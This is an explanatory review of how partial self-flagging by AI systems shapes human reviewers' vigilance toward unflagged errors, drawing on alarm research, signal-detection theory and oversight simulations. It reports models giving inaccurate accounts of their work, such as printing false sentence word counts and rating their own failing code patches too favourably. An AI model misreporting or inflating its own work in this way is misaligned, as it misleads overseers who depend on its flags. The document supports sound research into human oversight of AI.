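# How partial self-flagging by AI affects human vigilance toward unflagged errors

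## What self-flagging is and what vigilance means here

An AI system self-flags when it marks its own output or actions as possibly wrong. Self-flagging is partial when the system catches some of its errors and misses others. Suppose an AI system writes a forty-page report on a town's water supply and marks six passages as doubtful. A reviewer checks those six and then has to decide how carefully to read the rest. She could take the flags as a reason to distrust the whole report and check it line by line, or as a sign that the system has already checked the unmarked passages and found them sound. She can't tell from the report alone which unmarked sentences are wrong, because a sentence that the system got wrong with full confidence looks the same as one that it correctly judged to be sound.

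In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 18 people in almost this position. Each participant had to check two AI-written texts before handing them to an imaginary teammate, and could make only five checks per text. In one text, software boxed and ranked the doubtful spots. One participant said in the interview that if an error sat in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. A third, when not in a hurry, made an extra effort to look for problems outside the boxes. These few remarks don't show how common each response is, but they show that both ways of reading an unmarked sentence occur among people doing the same task.

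### Forms of self-flagging

The most literal form of self-flagging is highlighting. A speech-recognition program can shade the words it transcribed with low confidence. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a transcription system for lectures and interviews, says the benefit is that people can make corrections "without the need to read the whole transcription". Users who work this way treat every unshaded word as correct. *Contextual Pictograms for Repairing Multilingual ASR Errors* (2026) cites a dictation study in which shading made mistakes easier to spot if the confidence scores behind it were accurate, but not otherwise. People were inclined to believe misleading shading too. Self-flagging can also be graded. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built a research agent that attaches a confidence score to individual claims in its reports. Such a score becomes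 a flag once someone sets a threshold below which it counts as a warning.

A hedged sentence is a flag in words. "The reservoir probably dates from 1931" warns the reader, provided that she notices the "probably".

Some systems append a list of known problems to their answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a follow-up message prompts the model to report which instructions its answer met and where it was unsure. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It printed those numbers after the sentences even though the counts were wrong, then wrote in its report that it had not complied.

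An agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a code editor, can also flag by stopping to ask. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that its coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Many stops are not warnings. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. The unflagged items here are the actions the agent takes without asking.

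### The four outcomes

A flag of any form can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. The table sorts 1,000 items from an imaginary AI system, where an item might be a sentence, a transcribed word or an action.

| | Item is wrong | Item is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 (correct flag) | 20 (false flag) | 80 |
| Unflagged | 40 (missed error) | 880 (correct silence) | 920 |
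| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four quantities follow from it:

- The base rate is the share of all items that are wrong, flagged or not: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Flag precision is the share of flags that mark real errors: 60 of 80, or 75%. Alarm researchers call it positive predictive value (PPV).
- Flag recall is the share of real errors that get a flag: 60 of 100, or 60%. Alarm researchers call it the hit rate.
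- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged items that really are free of error: 880 of 920, or about 96%.

An unflagged item in this table is wrong about 4% of the time, compared with 10% for an item picked at random. The absence of a flag is therefore evidence that an item is correct, but it is much weaker evidence about the whole document, which still contains 40 unflagged errors.

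Those 40 missed errors are 4% of all items but 40% of all errors, and published figures use both denominators. OpenAI's 4.4% figure for "false negatives" is a share of all responses, because it measures the average chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to report it. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), on machine transcription of Old Nepali manuscripts, provides the counts needed to calculate a share of errors. The model's low-confidence marks covered 236 of 941 wrong tokens (small units of text), a recall of 25%.

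Precision and NPV also depend on how many errors the material contains. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, simulated a chemical plant with an alarm that caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Changing only the share of bad containers raised the alarm's precision from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowered its NPV from 0.98 to 0.41.

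All this counting requires agreement on what an item is, which is harder to reach for running text than for containers. When Mei and colleagues asked 12 readers to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in AI-written texts, the readers picked out single words, whole paragraphs, and sometimes the relation between two sentences. One reader wondered how an object that people had observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Both sentences may be correct by themselves, so a system that scores sentences one at a time may flag neither.

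### Compliance, reliance and vigilance

A person working with flags responds both to a flag and to its absence. The usual names for these responses, compliance and reliance, come from the engineering researcher Joachim Meyer. Compliance is acting as a flag suggests, and reliance is taking no precaution when there is no flag. Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) studied students who had to detect visual signals with the help of a warning indicator, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) set out the distinction in general terms. The reviewer of the water report complies when she checks the six marked passages and relies when she leaves the other pages alone, and she can do either without the other.

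Manzey and colleagues separately recorded how often participants sent a container back for rework after a red light, which marked it as suspect, and after a green light, which marked it as approved. The green light was an explicit approval, whereas any approval of an unmarked sentence has to come from the reader.

A third option is cross-checking, or looking at the underlying evidence before deciding whether to believe a flag or its absence. This is not always possible. Manzey and colleagues mention remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts, where the operator has only the alarm to go on. A document reviewer can usually open the source, but doing so takes time she could spend on something else. Experiments that rule out cross-checking are therefore less informative about document review than experiments that allow it but make it take time.

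Vigilance here means how often a person checks the unflagged items, how long she spends on them, and what share of the errors among them she finds. A person can score high on one measure and low on another. A reviewer who checks a random 92 of the table's 920 unflagged items will come across 4 of the 40 errors on average, and will find fewer if she checks badly. A reviewer who skims all 920 may find none, even though she has checked every item. These measures also need to be compared with the same task done without flags, since people may check AI output carelessly for reasons unrelated to flags.

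Checking unflagged items less can be reasonable. When 75% of flagged items are wrong and 4% of unflagged ones are, a reviewer short of time should start with the flagged items, and she may have good reason never to reach the rest. The concern in this literature is that reviewers will mistakenly treat an unflagged item as if someone had checked it and found it sound. A reviewer who does this will say that the report is fine, while one who only ran out of time can still tell her boss that she left most of it unchecked.

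### Ignored flags and trusted silence

Imperfect flags raise two worries that are easy to confuse. One is that many false flags may make people ignore flags. Alarm researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, meaning that people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones. It is a loss of compliance, and it affects the 60 errors that the system caught. The other worry is that good flags may make people stop checking everything else. That would be a rise in reliance, and it would affect the 40 errors that the system missed. Evidence that nurses or pilots ignore bad alarms does not show that people trust a good alarm too much when it is silent.

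The remedies can also conflict. Suppose users complain about false flags and the developer sets a stricter threshold, so the system now flags only 42 of the 1,000 items, 40 of them correctly. Precision rises from 75% to 95%, but recall drops from 60% to 40%, leaving 60 errors unflagged instead of 40. If precise flags encourage people to trust unflagged items, the change has added errors to the items people are now less inclined to check.

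Alarm research has not settled whether compliance and reliance are independent. In Meyer's account, compliance depends mainly on the alarm's precision and reliance mainly on its NPV. Manzey and colleagues note that some experiments support this separation, while in others false alarms also affected what people did when the alarm was silent.

### How a self-flagging AI differs from an alarm

Alarm research is relevant because it covers the same kind of situation, in which a device flags some items and not others, makes mistakes in both directions, and a person with other work to do has to respond. It also provides existing measures of how people respond when no alarm sounds, which is equivalent to an AI leaving an item unflagged.

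A self-flagging AI differs from an alarm because it judges its own work, using much the same knowledge that produced it. A smoke detector's failures, such as a flat battery, have little to do with the causes of a kitchen fire. But if an AI has the wrong year for an event, it will write that year, and the same false information will make the year look right when it checks the sentence. Its unflagged errors may be precisely the ones it cannot recognise.

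There is some direct evidence for this. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Lukas Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more from the same model. Flagging answers when the repeats disagreed with them would have missed four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, because all three repeats gave the same wrong answer. The numbers are tiny, but OpenAI reports the same pattern in its confession experiments, where almost all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake.

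Besides lacking the knowledge to spot an error, a model may leave it unflagged because it rates its own work too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code patches, which are proposed changes to a program. When the patches were presented in a fresh conversation as the user's, the models rated a working patch above a failing one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when a model rated its own patch in the conversation where it had written it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings were inflated most for patches that did not work. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself, and longer reasoning did not consistently improve the ratings.

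Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two causes by planting identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own text. Across 14 open-source models, successful corrections were on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own text, so the models often failed to use an ability they had. When models were shown errors they had made naturally, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui acknowledges that the remainder may reflect missing knowledge. If so, having the same model check its work in a fresh conversation would recover only a small part of what it failed to flag. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, so the size of the gap may differ in newer systems.

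Unflagged errors are therefore not a random sample of all the errors. The reviewer may still be well placed to find them, because her gaps in knowledge differ from the system's. Someone who grew up in the town, for example, might spot the wrong year at once. But unflagged errors tend to look ordinary. Thirteen of the 18 participants in Mei and colleagues' study said the marks drew their attention to factual details they would normally have assumed were correct, and one gave a person's birthplace as an example. A wrong birthplace would have gone unmarked if the system had been confident in it.

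## What the absence of a flag tells an overseer in theory

An overseer who knew how often an AI system makes mistakes, and how well it flags them, could use elementary probability to calculate how likely an unflagged item is to be wrong and whether it is worth checking. Without that calculation as a standard, nobody can say whether a reviewer who skips the unflagged items trusts them too much or is sensibly saving time.

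### The chance that an unflagged item is wrong

Call the base rate *b*, flag recall *r* and flag precision *q*. Correctly flagged errors then make up *br* of all items, and missed errors *b*(1 − *r*). Since only a share *q* of the flags are correct, the flags together cover *br*/*q* of the items and leave 1 − *br*/*q* without one. Dividing the missed errors by the unflagged items gives the chance that an unflagged item is wrong:

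*b*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *br*/*q*)

This equals one minus the NPV. The table applies it to 1,000 items, of which 100 are wrong.

| Recall | Precision | Flagged items | Unflagged items | Errors among the unflagged | Chance that an unflagged item is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 75 | 925 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 200 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | about 113 | about 887 | 10 | 1.1% |

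Cutting precision from 0.8 to 0.3 adds 125 false flags but barely changes the chance that an unflagged item is wrong, because false flags only remove correct items from the unflagged pile and leave the 40 missed errors in it. Higher recall removes errors from the pile, so an overseer's trust in unflagged items should depend on recall rather than precision.

Precision does matter when it is very low. If it falls to 0.1, the same as the base rate, the flags are no better than random, and an unflagged item is as likely to be wrong as a flagged one.

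Unflagged items can become less reliable even as flags become more precise. In the earlier example, the developer's stricter threshold raised precision to 95% but also raised the chance that an unflagged item was wrong from 4.3% to 6.3%.

Unfortunately, precision is much easier to observe than recall. An overseer who looks into each flag soon learns how many are false, but she learns about recall only by checking items that have no flag. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds this asymmetry into a simulation in which users learn whether an AI's answers are correct only when they verify them, and otherwise receive a noisier and more optimistic impression. A reviewer who stops checking unflagged items therefore no longer collects the evidence that could change her mind. Laboratory experiments suggest that people let precision affect how much they trust unflagged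 items, which is an understandable mistake but, by the formula above, mostly a mistake.

Measuring the error rate among unflagged items takes a lot of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for deciding when AI output no longer needs review. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit, a person needs to check about three divided by that limit items without finding an error. For a limit of 5%, the exact number is 59. If the true rate is 4.3%, the chance that all 59 items are error-free is about 7%. The overseer will usually find an error and then need a far larger sample, since 4.3% and 5% are hard to tell apart.

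An item may also lack a flag because the system never examined it. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a checker that examines a random sample of the claims in a document and passes the document if it finds nothing false. Suppose half of all documents are free of error and the other half each contain 5 false claims among 100. A check of 10 claims in a flawed document misses all 5 false ones 58% of the time, so a pass raises the chance that a document is free of error only from 50% to 63%. A Bayesian model of news headlines is based on the same ambiguity, since a headline without a warning label may have been examined and found true or may not have been examined.

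### When an unflagged item is worth checking

An item is worth checking when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss from an undetected error, exceeds the loss from spending time on the check. If an undetected error is 20 times as bad as spending that time, the item is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

Without flags, every item in the example has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a rational overseer checks all 1,000. If the AI flags errors with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.8, she checks the 75 flagged items and stops checking the other 925, because their 4.3% chance of error is below the 5% threshold for checking. She therefore misses the 40% of errors that the AI did not flag.

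Her decision is correct given how she weighs checking against missed errors. If we assume for now that a check always finds the error, checking everything takes 1,000 units. Checking only the flagged items takes 75 units, and the 40 errors she misses add a loss of 800, for a total of 875. She saves 125 units but lets through 40 errors instead of none. Anyone who counted only the errors would think the flags had made her complacent.

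The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss from an error equals the effort of 25 checks instead of 20, the break-even chance falls to 4% and she should go back to checking everything. It also matters who bears the loss, because a reviewer who will never hear about the errors she misses may consider them less serious than her employer would. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who decide whether to use an AI and how hard to check it, reaches the related conclusion that workers' rational choices can still lower the quality of the institution's output.

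The burden of a check also varies with the workload. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose tasks wait in line for human attention. When the line is long, time spent on one draft delays all the others. Reviewers in the model respond by raising the level of risk at which they examine a draft and by spending less time on the drafts they do examine. In the example here, if a backlog doubled the burden of a check, the break-even chance would rise to 10%. Even without flags, the overseer would then have no reason to prefer checking to not checking.

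Real reviewers can also check an item briefly instead of skipping it. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error than the minute before. The best checking time is then

*κ* ln(*p*/*p*\*)

where *κ* is the average time needed to find an error that is there, *p* is the chance of an error, and *p*\* is the chance below which checking does not pay. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that slips through costs 600. That puts *p*\* at about 0.85%. An item with a 10% chance of error deserves about 12 minutes of checking, one with a 4.3% chance about 8, and one with a 1.1% chance less than a minute and a half. If the overseer knows the true chances, she lets errors through at the same rate, 0.85%, in all three cases. She does miss a larger share of the errors where she checks less: about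 20% of them at a 4.3% chance of error, compared with 8.5% at a 10% chance. But the items she checks less also contain fewer errors, so no more of them slip through per item.

An overseer who treats unflagged items as correct spends too little time checking. In Lijo's example, a person who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per item, including the time lost to missed errors, provided that errors are common enough for her to keep checking a little. Someone who overestimates their frequency tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure how many errors the flags miss should therefore lean towards more checking.

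Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had to check figures in short financial briefs. When the instructions gave the drafts' true error rate of 30%, the model let no wrong figures through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The model almost always checked either everything or nothing, and switched near the point where the costs stated in its instructions balanced. The test shows little about people, because they rarely know these costs.

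### When flags reduce the number of errors found

Flags can lower total detection even though they help the overseer find the errors they mark. Let *h*₀ be the share of errors she finds without flags, *h*f the share of flagged errors she finds, and *h*u the share of unflagged errors she finds. With flags, she finds *r* × *h*f + (1 − *r*) × *h*u of all errors. This is less than *h*₀ when

*h*u < (*h*₀ − *r* × *h*f) / (1 − *r*)

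Suppose she finds 70% of errors without flags and 95% of the errors that carry one.

| Recall | Detection of unflagged errors at which the flags stop helping | Fall from 0.70 that the flags can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | none | any |

At a recall of 0.6, her detection of unflagged errors can fall by more than half before the flags lower total detection. At a recall of 0.2, a drop from 70% to below 64% is enough. A smaller loss of vigilance cancels the benefit when recall is low, because the gain comes from a few flagged errors while the loss applies to all the others. Once recall exceeds about 0.74, flags cannot lower total detection under these assumptions, even if she ignores every unflagged item. The transcription model for Old Nepali manuscripts gave low-confidence marks to only 25% of its wrong tokens. With the same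 detection rates, those marks would lower total detection if she caught less than 62% of the unflagged errors.

The rational overseer described earlier fails this test. If a check finds only 70% of errors, an item needs at least a 7.1% chance of being wrong to be worth checking. Without flags, she still checks everything and finds 70 of the 100 errors. With flags, she checks only the flagged items and finds 57. The time she saves outweighs the additional errors she misses, but her detection rate has fallen. An organisation that wants those errors found, even if checking takes longer, would have to tell her to keep checking unflagged items or reward her for doing so.

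Precision does not appear in the break-even condition. It matters only through its effect on the overseer's behavior. False flags may take up her time or lead her to dismiss correct ones, and precise flags may make her less vigilant about unflagged output.

The last column of the table assumes that flagged and unflagged errors are equally visible to a person, which may not be true. Suppose that, without flags, she would find 85% of the errors the system can flag but only 47.5% of those it cannot. At a recall of 0.6 that still averages 70%, and the break-even point is still 0.325. But the flags now mark errors she would mostly have caught anyway, and her detection of unflagged errors starts at 47.5%, so a fall of 15 percentage points would cancel the benefit, compared with 37.5 points before.

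If her knowledge differs from the system's, the flags could offset a much larger loss of vigilance. For example, she might find 60% of the flaggable errors and 85% of the others without help, which also averages 70%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the unfavorable case, in which checker and producer share the same weaknesses, for AI systems that verify other AI systems. Their errors become correlated, and output can get worse while measured verification seems stable.

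In an experiment, people may find fewer unflagged errors than flagged ones because they check unflagged output less, because a flag makes any error easier to find, or because the unflagged errors were harder to find to begin with. To isolate a loss of vigilance, the experimenter has to compare how often people find the unflagged errors with how often they find the same errors when nothing is flagged.

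### One threshold for flagged items and another for unflagged ones

Once the checking rule has led a reviewer to look at an item, she still has to judge whether it is wrong. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, describes that judgment. A date in the water report may seem slightly odd to her, and she has to decide how odd it must seem before she calls it wrong. Wrong dates tend to look odder than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so whatever threshold she picks, she will miss some errors and reject some correct dates. Sensitivity, or *d′*, measures how well she can tell the groups apart. It is the distance between their average oddness, in standard deviations.

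Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied this theory to a person working with an automated alarm. They treated the two as noisy sources of information whose errors partly coincide. Designers usually set an alarm for the best balance of hits and false alarms by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best results for the person and the alarm together, because the person changes strategy in response to it.

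The strategy uses two thresholds for how much evidence a person needs before concluding that there is a problem. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, credit the idea to a 1985 work by Robinson and Sorkin. A problem is more likely after an alarm, so the person should accept weaker evidence for it. When there is no alarm, she should require stronger evidence. In the terms of Meyer's normative analysis, compliance corresponds to the lowered threshold and reliance to the raised one. Meyer also lists influences unrelated to these probabilities, including features of the task and the operator.

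How far should silence raise the threshold? By Bayes' theorem, the evidence must become stronger by a factor of

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *r*)

where *f* is the share of sound items that the system wrongly flags. With a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.8, the factor is about 2.5. It falls to 2.1 if precision drops to 0.3, and rises to almost 10 if recall rises to 0.9 instead. Recall again does most of the work.

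*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an example in which the person and the aid are equally sensitive (*d′* = 1) and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. On a scale whose zero is midway between the means of the noise and signal distributions, the person's best threshold is −0.693 without an aid, −1.321 when the aid gives an alert, and 0.313 when it does not.

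With these thresholds, the person working alone would catch about 88% of problems. With the aid, she would catch 97% of the problems it signals but only 57% of those it misses, and her total would still be 88%. The aid would help by reducing the share of harmless cases she wrongly reports from 58% to 45%. Someone who uses an aid perfectly can therefore catch far fewer unflagged problems than she would alone. She has relied on it too much only if she has moved her threshold further than she should have.

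Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the most a person can gain from an aid. When both have a sensitivity of 1, the best combined sensitivity is about 1.3. An aid with half the person's sensitivity raises it only to about 1.08. If she trusts such an aid too much, she can do worse than she would alone. These gains are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that the person's information and the aid's are unrelated apart from the true state of the item. A reviewer and an AI that read the same misleading source would gain less.

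### Simulations of tired reviewers and benefit payments

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who, unlike the overseer considered so far, cannot give every item the attention it deserves. A guard program scores the risk of actions that an AI coding agent proposes, lets the low-risk ones run and escalates the rest to a person for approval. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%.

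With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy escalated 64% of the 125 test actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was escalated. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when everything was escalated. A guard that escalates fewer actions misses more dangerous ones, but the reviewer does better on those she sees.

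Turan's study is a model with no human participants, and Turan acknowledges that its main result follows from a fatigue curve that was chosen, not measured. The test actions also burden the reviewer more than usual, because 83 of the 125 counted as dangerous. Even a guard that escalated exactly those 83 would have exceeded a reviewer capacity of 50. In ordinary work, where most actions are safe, needless escalations would probably take more of the reviewer's attention than correct ones.

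In the model, however, higher recall does not always help. A developer can raise recall by flagging more items, but if the extra flags wear the overseer out, she will find a smaller share of the flagged errors. In the break-even example with a recall of 0.6, if her detection of flagged errors falls from 95% to 70%, the flags bring no gain, and any loss of vigilance towards unflagged items means she catches fewer errors overall.

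Turan's reviewer never sees an action that the guard lets run. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates a system in which people can still review unflagged cases. SNAP is the main food-assistance program in the United States, and from October 2027 states that get 6% or more of its payments wrong, measured in dollars, will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Using real audit records, Chohlas-Wood compared three ways to check cases before payment:

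- Risk scores alone: reviewers search the cases that a statistical model rates as most likely to contain an error.
- AI flags alone: reviewers check only the specific discrepancies that an AI system has flagged.
- Both together: reviewers check the flags, then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags are correct. No AI system or reviewers took part. The AI can never flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because that income leaves no trace in the file. Its recall across all errors is therefore below 80%.

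Of the 27 states and other jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, flags alone brought 19 below that level, risk scores alone 25, and the combination 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, the scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. Making the AI catch every error of the kinds it could detect raised the count for flags alone only to 21. Extending those kinds to include unreported income raised it to all 27. A reviewer who treated unflagged cases as cleared would have missed the kinds of error the AI could not detect, however well it flagged the others.

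The simulation leaves out any loss of vigilance that flags might cause. In the simulation, an ordinary search of one part of a case, such as earned income, succeeds half the time, whether or not the reviewer knows that the AI found nothing there. If that knowledge made people search less carefully, the combination would look less attractive.

Reviewers also missed errors in flagged cases, because under the combined approach they dealt with the flags and did not search the rest of the case. Chohlas-Wood also tried a version in which reviewers worked through cases in order of risk and searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases too. This version brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, including the District of Columbia, where the main version had not, but in most of them reaching that level took more reviewing time.

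## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and ignored warnings

People who respond to alarms at work rarely know the probabilities and losses they would need to decide rationally which ones to follow. They learn from experience how often an alarm is right. Experimenters have studied this learning by giving people false alarms and recording how they respond to later alarms.

### Threatened shocks that never came

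In *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Breznitz (1984) collected a long series of experiments on false alarms. He warned participants that a painful electric shock was coming, cancelled the threat, and later warned them again. He studied how afraid they were and whether they used an opportunity to protect themselves. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a Nautilus magazine article on disaster warnings, reports the main result, that every false alarm made the warning system less credible. After a cancelled threat, participants reacted to the next one with less fear.

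In one version, participants had three minutes before the shock, divided by three successive warnings, and were told they could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective action were related, so he then limited the time participants had to make it.

A person who has checked three flagged sentences in an AI-written report and found them all correct may well believe the fourth flag less, just as Breznitz's participants believed the next warning less. Unlike them, she is not afraid of the next warning, and she can look up the sentence to see whether the flag is right.

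### How often people answer an unreliable alarm

Breznitz's work showed that false alarms make a warning system less credible. Later experiments measured how much by varying the share of alarms that were true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding task that required mental and manual skill while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

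Probability matching is usually a poor strategy, though it sounds sensible. If all flags look alike, a reviewer who opens three quarters of them can't pick out the ones that mark real errors. The table shows the results of probability matching when a system correctly flags 60 errors and adds varying numbers of false flags.

| Flag precision | Flags in total | Flags she opens | Errors she finds | Flagged errors she passes over |
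|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 25% | 240 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

She opens 60 flags in every row, but finds fewer errors as precision falls. If an undetected error is 20 times as bad as the effort of a check, she should open every flag even at 25% precision, because the other 180 checks would prevent a loss equal to the effort of 900 checks. If an undetected error is only twice as bad as a check, she should open no flags at that precision. The students who answered all or none were therefore following the right kind of rule, though they may have chosen all when none was better, or the reverse.

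Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings instead of how often. Participants did a tracking task while an automated detector warned them of danger, and bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings. Participants responded quickly when the detector's precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middle-to-low precision, response times formed a short cluster and a long one. Responses slowed somewhere between a precision of 0.39, where they were still quick, and 0.25.

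Getty and colleagues found that participants' strategies were essentially optimal for the rewards on offer, so different rewards should change the point at which people slow down. The figures above are therefore not a general limit on human patience. Near-optimal strategies also reflect better on human judgment than probability matching does. The explicit bonuses and penalties may have helped, because participants knew what they would lose by responding slowly.

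Getty and colleagues' main concern was that even a very good detector can have low precision when danger is rare. The same will happen to AI flags as AI systems make fewer mistakes. The system in the first example, which flagged 60% of errors and about 2% of correct items, had a precision of 75%. If a new version made only 10 errors per 1,000 items instead of 100 and distinguished errors from correct output equally well, it would produce 6 correct flags and 22 false ones, a precision of 21%. People who responded as Getty and colleagues' participants did would then be slow to look at its flags, even though the system had become much more accurate.

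In *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (2020), Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger studied 122 airport security screeners who inspected cabin baggage with an automated explosives detector. The detector's precision also affected how often these professionals complied with its alarms. This matters for AI oversight because the screeners, unlike students responding to an artificial alarm, could judge the X-ray image for themselves.

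Competing work also affects how people respond to alarms. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, a dissertation reporting on 138 students, found that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm had modest but reliable effects on how often, how fast and how accurately people responded. In a 2000 paper on mistrust of alarms, Bliss and Dunn found that people handled alarms worse when their main task became more demanding. A reviewer with many other documents to check may therefore ignore flags that she would have opened on a quiet day, even if the same share of them are correct.

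### False alarms that make sense

The experiments above all treat false alarms as equivalent. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested that assumption with 64 drivers in a simulator. One group had no collision warnings, and a second had warnings only before real hazards. The other two groups heard 17 alarms each, of which only five came before events that required the driver to act. The 12 needless alarms came at random for one of these groups, and for the other came when a driver could see what had set them off, such as another car parking.

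Both systems had a precision of 29%, but the random alarms reduced drivers' trust and their compliance with later warnings, while the understandable alarms increased both. Lees and Lee concluded that the rates of hits and false alarms don't capture everything about alarms that matters to the people who hear them.

For AI flags, this suggests that the reason for a false flag may matter as much as how many there are. A reviewer can see why a system would flag an unusual date that turns out to be right, but if it flags the statement that Paris is in France, she learns only that its flags make no sense. A developer who measures precision would count both as the same mistake. However, the drivers in the simulator got warnings far more often than those in a road test that Lees and Lee mention, who got about one per 100 miles. A larger number of understandable but needless alarms could also still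 become annoying.

### Is there a reliability below which an aid does harm?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies to compare people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. The aid's benefit fell as its reliability fell, and the line they fitted reached zero benefit at a reliability of about 70%. Below that, people on average did better without the aid. Performance depended more strongly on reliability when people had a heavy workload.

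A person who completely ignored a bad aid should do about as well as without it, so that harm needs explaining. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, suggest that people depend on aids less as the aids get worse, but many still depend on them somewhat even when they would do better to ignore them. They put the reliability below which ignoring the aid is better at about 75%, though the exact number is uncertain. If their explanation is right, poor aids do harm partly because people trust them too much, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect.

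The 70% figure is not a suitable minimum standard for AI flags because it measures reliability, the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, whether it raises an alarm or stays silent. The system in the first example is 94% reliable because it classifies 940 of 1,000 items correctly, yet it misses 40% of the errors. A system that never flagged anything would be 90% reliable, because 90% of the items are correct. Problems are often far more common in laboratory studies. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, about half of the approaching aircraft were on a conflicting course, so an alert that never sounded would have been right only about half the time.

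A single reliability score also does not distinguish an aid's false alarms from its misses. The synthesis is more useful as evidence that aids can hurt than as a guide to how precise flags need to be.

### Air traffic controllers and tornado warnings

If false alarms alone made people ignore warnings, air traffic controllers would probably do so, because many of their conflict alerts are false. Software issues these alerts when two aircraft appear to be heading too close to each other. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined records of 495 alerts from real operations and classed 45% as false, with a range from 28% to 58% between control centers.

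Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones, or that controllers at those centers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. A controller who answered alerts by probability matching, with no other information, would have left roughly half of the true alerts unanswered.

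Controllers, unlike the laboratory participants, can see for themselves what the software is monitoring. They can ignore an alert because they have looked at the two aircraft and judged them safe, so a low response rate need not mean they have stopped paying attention. The false conflict alerts may also have resembled Lees and Lee's understandable alarms, since a controller can see that two aircraft are converging even when they will pass safely.

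A simpler possible explanation is that too few of the controllers' alerts were false to cause a cry-wolf effect. At each center, between 42% and 72% of alerts were true, which is above the range in which Getty and colleagues' participants slowed down. In hospitals, where false alarms can be much more frequent, staff do report alarm fatigue.

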